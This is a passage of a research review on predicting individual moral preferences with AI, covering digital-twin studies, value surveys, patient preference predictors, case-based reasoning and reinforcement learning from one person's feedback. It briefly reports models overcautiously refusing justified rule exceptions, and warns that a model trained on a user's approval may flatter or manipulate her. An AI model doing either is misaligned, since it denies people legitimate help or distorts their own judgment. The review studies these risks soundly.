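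A better test measures, for each question separately, whether the people the model predicted would give higher answers actually did. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone gets no credit, even if that answer is the most common one.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study so far of digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as particular people. The researchers made each twin by putting one participant's complete answers from *Twin-2K-500* (2025) in the prompt. This public dataset contains answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions each, on subjects including personality, economic choices and reasoning. The researchers then invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as privacy, fairness, politics and hiring algorithms, and gave the twins the same questions.

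Accuracy in the table below is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

| Information given to the twin | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
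| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' 75% accuracy was only two percentage points higher than that of a twin given no information about its human, which scored 73%. Giving twins hundreds of their humans' answers did not make them significantly more accurate than giving them demographics alone. The answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. People's own inconsistency must explain some of the shortfall, but hardly most of it, because the participants' earlier answers had been fairly stable when the researchers repeated the questions.

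The twins date from 2025, and the topics were only partly moral. More recent work on personality has found the same problem. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) tested whether models could predict people's questionnaire scores from texts those people had written. Many predictions stayed close to what the model would predict for anyone. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the most convincing exception for some traits.

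### Predicting individual values

Two studies test more directly how well models can predict individuals' values. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, built a test called IndieValueCatalog from about 93,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. The survey covers religion, politics, trust and ethics, and the answers came from more than 70 countries. For each of 800 people, a model received up to 200 of the person's answers, rewritten as statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". It then had to choose the person's answers to 39 other questions. The researchers repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions.

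In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for roughly two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and answered the questions again two weeks later. A November 2026 version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a current model. The researchers withheld the answer to each target question and removed target questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

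The table gives the share of answers each method got right. The two columns come from different surveys with different numbers of options, so scores are only meaningfully comparable within a column.

| Basis for the prediction | World Values Survey, GPT-4o (2024) | General Social Survey, Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 45.4% | 35% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 65.0% | 59.3% |
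| Model with no personal information | 54.8% | – |
| Model with demographics | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| Model with the person's other survey answers | 63.5% | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | – | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | – | 72.8% |
| Statistical method using other people's answers | 73.7% | 72.6% |
| Smaller language model trained on other people's answers | 74.7% | 75.2% |
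| The same person two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

The 2024 result seems to weaken the reply from pretraining. After reading 200 of a person's answers, GPT-4o predicted her other answers slightly less accurately than if it had always chosen the world's most common answer. However, GPT-4o wasn't told the most common answers and would have had to guess them. The 200 answers did help a great deal on some subjects, such as ethical norms, where the survey asks whether acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified. They raised accuracy on those questions from 65.5% to 77.8%, but made no difference on economic values.

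The statistical method shows that those answers contained more information than GPT-4o extracted. It found the respondents who shared the most answers with the person and used their majority answer to the new question as its prediction. The method used no understanding of religion or ethics, but it had a record of which views tend to go together, which GPT-4o apparently lacked.

Pretraining still seems to have helped. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on about 1,600 examples per question from other respondents, and it reached 74.7%. The similarity method scored 70.4% when it could search only 1,600 people. A pretrained network can apparently learn how values cluster from fewer people, but it still needs their answers.

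Claude Opus 5.5 did much better without any such training. Given the interview and the survey answers, its accuracy was two thirds of the way from that of always predicting the most common answer to the rate at which participants gave the same answers two weeks apart. It also matched a statistical method trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. The newer model and the richer material may both have contributed to the improvement.

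Park and colleagues also used 200 of the participants to test whether the simulations resembled particular people or just people in general. Simulations built from demographics agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time. This is evidence that the simulations can predict individuals, and it weakens the third premise considerably.

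Removing a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining material, equivalent to 24 minutes of conversation, provided about three quarters of the improvement over always giving the most common answer. A care robot could collect that much in an afternoon if its owner was willing to talk. But some of the success came from retrieval rather than insight. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one target question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten.

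The improvement from interviews and surveys also disappeared when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for simulations with interviews and surveys, 0.27 for those with demographics, and 0.28 for simply predicting the average choice. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21, so there was room for better predictions. The failure to predict these choices better matters less for a robot that should follow what its owner thinks right than for one that treats her conduct as evidence of her values.

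These surveys also ask about attitudes in general terms. Someone's view on whether lying can ever be justified is quite different from a decision about whether to tell her sister the truth about a diagnosis. The kidney experiment tested particular moral decisions, but its newest model came out in 2025. A fair test of the reply would combine the experiment's method with interviews and a model from late 2026.

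### Personas and stereotypes

Describing a person's demographics to a model can change its moral judgments without making them more like that person's own. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) created 500 personas by randomly combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Using these personas, four models from 2024 and 2025 judged who was to blame in 131 real relationship disputes. Ideology and personality affected the judgments most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the person telling the story least, and authoritarian-right personas blamed them most.

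The researchers note that these differences resemble findings about human groups. But the personas did not represent actual people, so we cannot tell from the study whether a particular conservative would have given the conservative persona's answer. A model that exaggerates how conservatives tend to judge may get the direction of the group difference right and still be wrong about many conservatives.

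Park and colleagues found signs of stereotyping in simulations of real people. When they gave the model a short paragraph in which a participant described herself, its answers agreed more with a demographic stereotype than with the participant, by 15.6 percentage points. When it had the interview and survey answers, its predictions agreed more with the participant, by 3.6 points. That lead is modest for a two-hour interview, but it suggests that more personal detail reduces stereotyping.

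A persona also has to give consistent answers. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 100 personas and asked each persona the same 30 moral questions ten times, at a setting that keeps randomness low. On a scale from 0 to 5, a persona's answers typically varied by about 0.01 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and by about 0.3 points in the least steady models. Differences between personas were larger, at roughly 0.7 to 1 point. So a persona can produce distinctive and fairly steady moral answers, but those answers may still be a caricature of the person it is meant to represent.

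### Personal moral advisers

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral adviser" that would help people live up to their own principles. The user would tell it which moral principles she accepts, and it would gather the relevant facts and advise her which option fits those principles best. The idea comes from the "ideal observer" in moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who is fully informed, impartial and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu changed it so that the advice depends on each user's values.

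An adviser of this kind should tell the user what her own principles require, unlike a digital twin, which predicts what she will do. The adviser therefore needs her principles more than a record of her behaviour. This reduces the amount of data needed, but it assumes that she can state her principles and knows how they rank when they conflict.

It also assumes that a model will apply principles once it has them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested this in medicine by adding statements of a patient's preferences to clinical cases and checking whether four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025, changed their recommendations. The models differed in which values they favoured by default and in how much they responded to the patient's preferences. This was a small pilot study, but it suggests that even when a prompt states a value outright, a model may not give it the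 weight the patient intended.

### Predicting what a patient would want

Medicine has the most developed proposal, because patients often cannot be asked what they want. Earp, Savulescu and colleagues begin with the case of a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives' predictions of what a patient would want are only slightly better than chance in research settings.

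In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use many people's survey answers about hypothetical treatments to predict what a patient of a given age, sex and background would choose. Critics replied that survey data are the wrong kind of evidence. The strictest version of the objection holds that a decision made for someone should rest only on reasons and values she would have considered herself. She would be unlikely, for example, to refuse tube feeding on the grounds that most women her age refuse it.

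The personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, is meant to answer this objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, health records, questionnaires and recorded conversations with doctors. It would estimate which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

Nobody had completed and formally tested such a model by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reviewed the debate in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The closest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used machine-learning methods other than language models and survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants. It trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographics,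 one used information likely to be in health records, and one added details of the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners.

The models were more accurate than partners, but this does not establish that they captured individual values, because even the model given only demographics was more accurate than partners. The 70.6% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common answer was correct.

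Earp and colleagues are encouraged by an interview study in which a model's accuracy was about 85%. This seems to be the original result of the study by Park and colleagues. Peng and colleagues explain that this figure was the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In the 2026 version, giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on the same measure. The evidence for a P4 is promising, but less so than the 85% figure suggests.

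Critics worry that a fine-tuned model might reproduce the majority view in its pretraining data when the patient's view is unusual. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that better fine-tuning could solve, and quote another commentator's suggestion to "build them and find out". Testing the predictions will be difficult, since an unconscious patient cannot confirm them and one who recovers may have changed her mind. Researchers can test a P4 on healthy people with hypothetical cases, but healthy people may misjudge what life in a hospital bed would be like.

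Making a P4 more accurate can also weaken the moral case for it. Its supporters value it because it relies on the patient's own words, but in the survey experiments, the most accurate models had also learned from other people's answers to the same questions. Earp and colleagues allow for a version that starts from population data, which would probably predict better but would readmit some of the evidence that critics of the original predictor wanted to exclude. Even a P4 adapted only to the patient's words would begin with a language model trained on text by millions of strangers. Objecting to all evidence from other people would therefore rule out nearly every workable predictor, and most of what a relative would go on as well. A weaker version of the objection is more convincing. It allows evidence from others to help interpret what the patient said, but not to override it.

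A P4 may be most useful while the patient can still make her own decisions. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that the model could draft an advance directive, a document setting out her wishes about future treatment, for her to correct. Fixing a wrong prediction would then take her a few minutes.

### Sensitive data and influence on the user

Personalizing a model relies on material that people rarely show to anyone. A value profile built from emails and medical records could reveal someone's religion, politics and fears about death to an insurer or an employer. Earp and colleagues respond that people could consent in advance and that open models can run on a local computer, so the data need not leave it. These measures address much of the risk to the patient, but they do less to protect friends whose messages are in the data and who may never have consented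 to its use.

Critics of the P4 object that people present an edited version of their lives on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people may also polish their answers in a conversation about future care, for example by sounding more devoted to their families than they are. They are right that both sources have this problem, but an interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible with an archive of posts.

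Jiang and colleagues also worry that a system closely fitted to someone's values could manipulate her political views or weaken her independent thinking. A model that predicts which considerations move her can be used to choose arguments that will persuade her. If its developers train it on her approval, it may learn to flatter her.

A language model adapted to one person can influence that person's decisions without anyone having bad intentions. Suppose a woman cannot decide whether to forgive her brother, and the model replies that someone with her values would. She may find this persuasive just because it is presented as a description of her. If she then forgives him, the system will record her decision as evidence that the description was right, although she might just as easily have decided not to.

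## Moral situations that occur only once

A woman may only once in her life have to decide whether to forgive her brother, so her answers to other questions may be a poor guide to what she would want. The fourth premise of the argument against learning is that many moral situations are like this. But people call a situation one-off for three reasons, and each causes different problems for a learning system.

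### Three meanings of "one-off"

A situation is **unique** if its combination of morally relevant facts has never occurred before. Even a daily medication reminder can be unique. One evening the resident has a visitor, has slept badly and has already refused once, and that exact combination may never recur. But if the robot embarrasses her in front of her visitor, it can be more discreet next time, and she can tell it every evening how she would have liked it to behave.

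A decision may be **irreversible** even if the situation is not unique. Withdrawing life support is irreversible, for example, but the patient's condition and family circumstances may closely match those of many earlier patients. She may also have discussed the decision many times while she was well.

A system may also have only one answer from a person. The EXOSOUL questionnaire asked respondents only once whether they would donate to Wikipedia, although the situation is ordinary and a reader who regrets ignoring the request today can donate tomorrow.

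| Example | Do the same facts recur? | Can anyone try again? | Can the person answer repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight's medication reminder | No | Yes, tomorrow | Yes |
| Withdrawing life support | Often, with other patients | No | Yes, in advance |
| One questionnaire item | Yes | Yes | No |

Irreversibility rules out learning by trial and error, which is a serious problem for reinforcement learning because it needs many trials. A system can still use what a patient has said to predict what she would want, although a wrong prediction does much more harm when it can't be undone. Having only one answer from her is a shortage of data, so it belongs under the third premise. That answer may be a mistake, but her answers to related questions can partly make up for it.

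The main difficulty in predicting a person's moral preferences is that some situations are unique. If a person has said nothing about situations like the present one, collecting more answers of the same kind won't improve the prediction.

### Particularism and the generalist reply

Moral particularists think that morality does not depend on principles, and Jonathan Dancy has defended an especially radical version of this view. His best-known argument starts from holism about reasons, the idea that a feature favouring an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

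The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour is often a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason to make it, and in some settings it may be a reason to keep quiet. If everyone is unduly gloomy, the humour may be a stronger reason than usual.

Holism is a good objection to the simplest models of moral preferences, such as the logistic choice model from the kidney studies, because these models give a feature the same weight in every case.

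Generalists, who think morality does depend on principles, reply that a principle can take context into account. Suppose F is 1 if a remark is funny and 0 if it isn't, and O does the same for offensiveness. A person might judge remarks by this formula:

score = 2F − O − 3(F × O)

A remark scores 2 if it is funny but not offensive, −1 if it is offensive but not funny, and −2 if it is both. Humour therefore improves an inoffensive remark and makes an offensive one worse, as holism allows, but the formula is still a general rule.

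Dancy objects that if holism is true, any such rules would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that people with good moral judgment can handle a wide range of new cases, which would be hard to explain unless a limited number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. Some critics think that this exaggerates how good anyone's judgment is and that even a wise person may fail in completely new circumstances.

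A learning system needs regularities, but not exceptionless principles. Twenty features that are each present or absent can combine in about a million ways. If the verdict on each combination were unrelated to the others, neither a person nor a machine could learn from past cases how to judge a new one. If features interacted only in pairs, 210 weights would be enough, one for each feature and one for each pair. That is a lot to learn from one person, but other people's answers could show which pairs usually matter.

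Holism also requires that features recur. Humour can count in favour of one remark and against another only if both remarks are funny. Dancy's argument therefore shows that features interact, but it does not show that moral situations have nothing in common.

### Moral sensitivity

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), the Utrecht philosopher Joris Graff follows Martha Nussbaum in arguing that some morally relevant features, such as the shared history of two friends, do not recur even in principle. Handling them takes moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how. Graff thinks that this skill cannot be reduced to rules and that current kinds of artificial moral agent cannot fully possess it.

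Graff's example is a healthcare robot whose patient refuses his medicine. Whether the robot should alert his family depends partly on how overbearing they are. Designers could write a rule that mentions overbearing families, but they would need more rules to recognize such families from tones of voice, the frequency of visits and countless other signs.

The case against learned systems comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that people can continue any finite set of examples in indefinitely many ways. A child whose parents scold her for grabbing a red toy could conclude that only red toys are forbidden. According to Graff, children rarely reason like this because they share a "form of life" with the adults who teach them. They have similar bodies and feelings, and their upbringing helps them see the point of an example. A neural network gets only examples and labels, so a good record doesn't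 guarantee that it will judge new cases as people would.

A robot might correctly learn to stop a forgetful patient on a gluten-free diet from buying bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, it might stop the patient from buying that too, because it has learned to react to the shape of a loaf rather than to the harm gluten does.

More training examples have largely prevented such mistakes in image recognition, but Graff gives two reasons why moral cases are harder. A photograph contains everything an image classifier needs, whereas a moral decision may depend on sounds, gestures and shared memories that no training example includes. Society also changes quickly, and new technologies create situations that the training data could not have covered.

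Graff's argument works best against networks that learn from labels alone, like Guarini's early classifier of cases of killing and letting die. A pretrained language model also learns from text in which people explain why something was wrong, compare it with other cases and ask each other how they would feel. That text very probably mentions gluten-free bread, and users can tell the model about products the text doesn't cover. The model still doesn't share a human form of life, but that matters here only if it leads the model to judge new cases wrongly, which researchers can test.

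The point about shared memories is harder to answer. If a resident wants to keep her daughter out of her affairs because of an old quarrel she has never mentioned, no amount of training will reveal this to her robot. But a new human carer wouldn't know either, and would have to ask.

Graff accepts that machines could make moral decisions in limited public domains, such as sorting patients after a disaster, where people may want impersonal rules. This does little to support personalisation, because individual moral preferences matter least in those domains.

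Like Graff, Berberich and Diepold (2018) draw on Aristotle in *The Virtuous Machine*, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion. Aristotle thought young people lack practical wisdom because it concerns particulars, which "become familiar from experience". Berberich and Diepold infer that machine learning suits ethics better than fixed rules do. They are right that the importance of particulars is not in itself an objection to learning, but this leaves open whether training data can replace the experience Aristotle had in mind.

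### Learning which cases are alike

A system can judge a moral situation that occurs only once if it has learned which differences from earlier cases matter. Every new photograph is unique too. If a dog moves a few centimetres, many of the pixels change, but a trained network can still recognise the dog because training has made the network's output insensitive to such changes.

People agree less about which moral cases are alike than about which photographs show dogs, so it matters whose sense of similarity a system learns. For example, suppose Clara and Ines both think it wrong to pick ripe fruit from a tree in the EXOSOUL questionnaire's private park. If the fruit is instead rotting on the ground and the owner has no use for it, Clara still thinks it wrong to take any because it isn't hers, while Ines thinks it is fine because nobody loses anything.

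**Case-based reasoning** is a method that makes such judgments of similarity explicit. The program stores earlier cases with their verdicts. Given a new case, it finds the most similar stored one, adapts that verdict if necessary, and stores the result for later use. Truth-Teller, the 1994 program that compared dilemmas about telling the truth, was an early example in ethics. One simple measure of the distance between cases a and b is:

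d(a, b) = w₁|a₁ − b₁| + w₂|a₂ − b₂| + …

Each term is the difference between the cases in one feature, multiplied by that feature's weight. The smaller the total, the more alike the cases are. The next table uses two features to describe the fruit and a second case on which the women agree.

| Case | Belongs to someone who hasn't given permission | Owner loses something useful | Clara | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
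| Ripe fruit on the park's tree | 1 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wild blackberries on common land | 0 | 0 | Fine | Fine |
| Rotting fruit on the park's ground | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |

Suppose Clara gives ownership a weight of 3 and loss a weight of 1. For her, the rotting fruit is at a distance of 1 from the ripe fruit and 3 from the blackberries, so the program predicts "wrong". Ines has the opposite weights, so her distances are 3 and 1, and the program predicts "fine".

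Clara and Ines had given identical verdicts before, so those verdicts could not have revealed this difference. A program that used the same weights for everybody would be wrong about one of them. But one more question could distinguish them, such as whether they would borrow an absent neighbour's ladder without asking. The program could learn from other people's judgments that ownership and loss are often important, and Clara and Ines would only need to supply the weights. The EXOSOUL project also relies on a measure of how similar situations are.

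The example is easy because someone has already chosen the features. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, call the problem of choosing them the "moral chunking problem". People effortlessly pick out morally relevant events from experience, but a machine must be given a way to do this. They add that moral judgments depend on who is perceiving the situation, so Clara and Ines might differ over the features as well as the weights. If Clara cares about trust between neighbours, the ladder is a poor guide to her view of the fruit.

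A pretrained model doesn't need a hand-made list of features. It converts a description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which reflects how people use the words in its training text. Programs often compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of how large the numbers are overall. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

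This captures similarity of topic and wording better than moral similarity. "The owner gave permission" and "the owner refused permission" would probably get a high score, although the difference may determine whether taking the fruit is wrong. Zhu and Lazar (2026) use embeddings to compare lists of moral considerations in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, but they warn that the scores are not sensitive to normative content and have a language model check the matches.

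When a language model gives a verdict, its layers combine the facts in the description rather than just looking up the nearest embedding, so the word "refused" can reverse its answer. Experiments are needed to measure how well it does this in unfamiliar cases.

### How well models judge new exceptions

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on 148 cases in which someone might be justified in breaking a rule. The rules forbade jumping a queue, interfering with other people's property, and "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. The researchers had invented the camp rule, so the models were unlikely to have seen exceptions to it in their training text.

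The queue cases came from *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which studied how people judge queue-jumping in a range of situations. About 88% of participants would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar go first, but only 5% would do the same for a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours.

The early models mostly missed such distinctions. Always following the rule would have matched the majority in 60.8% of the 148 cases. Delphi matched it in 61.3%, and InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 64.4%. Nearly all of the two models' mistakes came from applying a rule too strictly. Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose before giving a verdict. Accuracy rose only to 66.0%, but the model recognised more of the exceptions.

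The correlation between how similarly cases were worded and how similar InstructGPT's verdicts on them were was only 0.19 across all the cases, but it was 0.90 among those about a bathroom queue. In that group, the model may have relied on the wording when it should have considered the reason for jumping the queue.

Later models could also be too strict. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly refused to make exceptions before fine-tuning. GPT-4o still did so after training on people's yes-or-no answers, but came much closer to human decisions after training on their explanations. This makes sense because an explanation can include the fact that justified the exception, which a "yes" leaves out. But Gemini improved with both kinds of training, and did slightly better with the yes-or-no answers.

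Before a model can judge an exception, it has to notice the fact that might justify one. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill in two experiments. Six models and members of the public listed the morally relevant features of 12 situations, and other people judged which of two lists was better. The first experiment used published situations in which the moral issues were fairly obvious. Four models did better than the public and none did worse. For the second, the researchers used new situations, removed morally loaded language and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. Three models did worse than the public and none did better.

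The differences were modest. By the study's estimates, judges would prefer the list from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The researchers had also chosen the best human response for each situation, so the models were compared with better than average human answers. Still, the drop suggests that tests with tidy descriptions overestimate how well these models, all from 2024 or early 2025, would handle everyday situations at home.

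Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about newer models, though Lazar also worked on that study. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When three leading models simply discussed the dilemmas, they covered 68% to 72% of the philosophers' points. When asked to write their own lists, they covered 84% to 89%. The models also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

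This is decent evidence that models can name most of the considerations in a written dilemma. But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024, scored 81% on the same test, which suggests that a long list of standard moral concerns will match most of what philosophers write. Such a list could remind a robot to ask about privacy or family history, but it would not show which concern should decide the case.

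A more direct test of moral similarity is whether a change of facts affects a model's verdict in the same dilemmas in which it affects people's. Sauter and Schirmer measured this for each kind of added context in the experiment described earlier. For the six models they list as best aligned, the correlations with people ranged from −0.12 to 0.61, and most were below 0.45. With only 20 dilemmas, correlations that low could easily be due to chance. The researchers could also make a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activity, and they suggest that a personal assistant might need such adjustments to reflect a particular set of values.

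Even a model that matched the majority on every exception would be wrong about some individuals. In one of the summer camp cases, a girl cannonballs into the pool to escape a bee, and about 70% of respondents thought this was all right. None of these experiments tested whether a model could predict who would be in the other 30%. The example of Clara and Ines suggests how a system might do so, but it is invented and has only two features.

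Someone facing a new situation may also have no view to predict until she has thought about it. Génova, Moreno and González (2023) argue in *Machine Ethics* that moral reasoning is more than imitating what other people do, and it also seems to be more than repeating one's own past verdicts. In the kidney interviews, some people changed their minds just because the interviewer asked for their reasons. If a medication reminder raises a new problem, the robot can ask the resident what she thinks and give her time to decide. No one can ask an unconscious patient on life support, who may never have considered the question.

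## Reinforcement learning from one person's feedback

Because a robot might give medication reminders every day, it could also learn from how its owner reacts to them. If she snaps at the robot for reminding her in front of a visitor, next time it can wait until the visitor has left. This is reinforcement learning with one person as the source of the rewards. She doesn't have to describe her values or fill in a questionnaire, but she has to put up with the robot's mistakes. What pleases her may also differ from what she thinks is right.

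### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the learner's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states, such as "pill missed, visitor present"
- a set of actions, such as reminding her, waiting or ringing her daughter
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives the number the learner receives for taking action a in state s
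- a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.

The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so designers have to include any relevant history in the state. Suppose the robot promised yesterday not to mention the pill before dinner. If the state records only the time and the pill, the robot cannot learn to keep that promise, however long it trains. Designers can add the promise to the state, but each yes-or-no fact they add doubles the number of states.

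Moral judgments enter this framework mainly as reward. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) give the learner two rewards, one for its task and one for ethics. In their version of the public civility game, the task reward favours throwing the rubbish aside, because going to the bin causes a delay, while the ethical reward favours taking it to the bin without hurting the other player. The designers combine the two rewards so that ethics takes priority. They judge actions both by whether they break a moral norm and by how praiseworthy they are, so an action can be good without being obligatory.

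In that game the designers decide what counts as civil, whereas in a personalised system the reward would come from the resident, who might press a button, thank the robot or scold it.

### The Q-learning update

Q-learning is a standard method for finding a good policy by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each action it updates the estimate:

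Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is its estimate of the value of the best action a′ available there. The expression in square brackets is the gap between the program's new and old estimates of the value of the action it took. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the program corrects.

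For example, suppose the robot's estimate for reminding the resident in front of a visitor is 0.2. It reminds her, and she says it humiliated her, which counts as a reward of −1. The best action in the next state has an estimate of 0.5. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the gap is −1 + 0.45 − 0.2 = −0.75, and the new estimate is 0.2 − 0.075 = 0.125.

One scolding has barely changed the robot's estimate of how much its user likes an action. A higher learning rate would make the robot learn faster, but it would also make it overreact to feedback given in a bad mood. The robot must also sometimes try actions that look worse, because otherwise it could never discover that it had rated them too low. Doing this in a game loses a few points, but in someone's home it means occasionally doing things the robot expects her to dislike.

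### The cost of trial and error

A resident's reactions vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot, such as how well she slept. To tell whether she really prefers one kind of reminder to another, the robot has to average over many occasions. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of trials of each action, and d is the difference between the actions' average rewards in standard deviations (how far a single reward typically falls from its average). The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

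| Difference in standard deviations | Trials of each action | Days needed at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.25 | 251 | 502 |

A difference of half a standard deviation, which is quite noticeable, therefore takes about four months of daily reminders to establish. A learning program can act sooner by gradually favouring the action that looks better. This spares the resident some bad reminders but makes the program more likely to settle on the wrong action after an unlucky run.

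Four months of slightly annoying reminders may be tolerable, but the calculation covers only one state. If her reaction depends on whether she has a visitor, whether she slept badly and whether she has already refused, there are eight states. Learning each one separately would take 1,008 days, or nearly three years.

The method cannot be used for grave decisions such as withdrawing life support, which is irreversible and so does not allow even a second trial, let alone 63. Even when a decision can be repeated, the trials may disturb people too much. For example, a robot should not have to call a woman's daughter at three in the morning 63 times to learn that the woman objects.

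### Simulation, demonstrations and comparisons

The usual reply is to let the program make its mistakes in a simulator. This works well for learning the results of actions, such as how a delay affects the dose or how long a battery lasts. But before the program could learn the resident's reactions this way, designers would have to build a simulated resident, which requires knowing the preferences the robot is supposed to learn.

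The robot could instead watch what she does and use inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards that would explain it. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who always chooses option a over b and c. Any reward function that ranks option a highest explains these choices, so they don't show which of b and c the person prefers.

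Behaviour is also imperfect evidence of moral views. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that learning from what people do may align a machine with their habits without making it ethical. Most of the Wikipedia readers in the EXOSOUL questionnaire would not donate, whatever they thought they ought to do. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, warn that as algorithms improve, the gap between observed and true preferences may become the main limit on user satisfaction. Some preferences are also difficult to demonstrate at all, such as how insistently a woman wants to be reminded, which she cannot show by reminding herself.

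Comparisons avoid several of these problems. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, much as evaluators compare a chatbot's answers. The program then fits a reward function to her choices, usually by applying the logistic formula from the kidney experiments to the difference between the trajectories' total rewards. She can compare two bad options that she would never take, so the program can learn how b ranks against c. She can also compare two accounts of a hospital stay without anybody going through either, which makes the method usable for grave decisions. But she is judging descriptions, and may feel differently about the real events. She will also answer only a limited number of questions, probably too few for the program to learn a complicated reward function from scratch.

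### One reward for each value

Multi-objective reinforcement learning requires less input from each person. The program receives a separate reward for each value, such as health or privacy, and keeps a Q estimate for each. It then combines the estimates into one score using the person's weights.

Suppose a robot can either send a woman's daughter a daily report on her pills (option A) or keep a record that only the woman can see (option B).

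| Option | Health | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A: daily report to the daughter | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: private record | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If health has a weight of w and privacy has the rest, 1 − w, the scores are:

A = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

B = 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.4w

The two are equal when 1.1w = 0.6, so her choice changes at a health weight of about 0.55. If she chooses A, her weight is above that point, but it could be 0.56 or 0.95. A second question about options that balance at a different weight would narrow the range.

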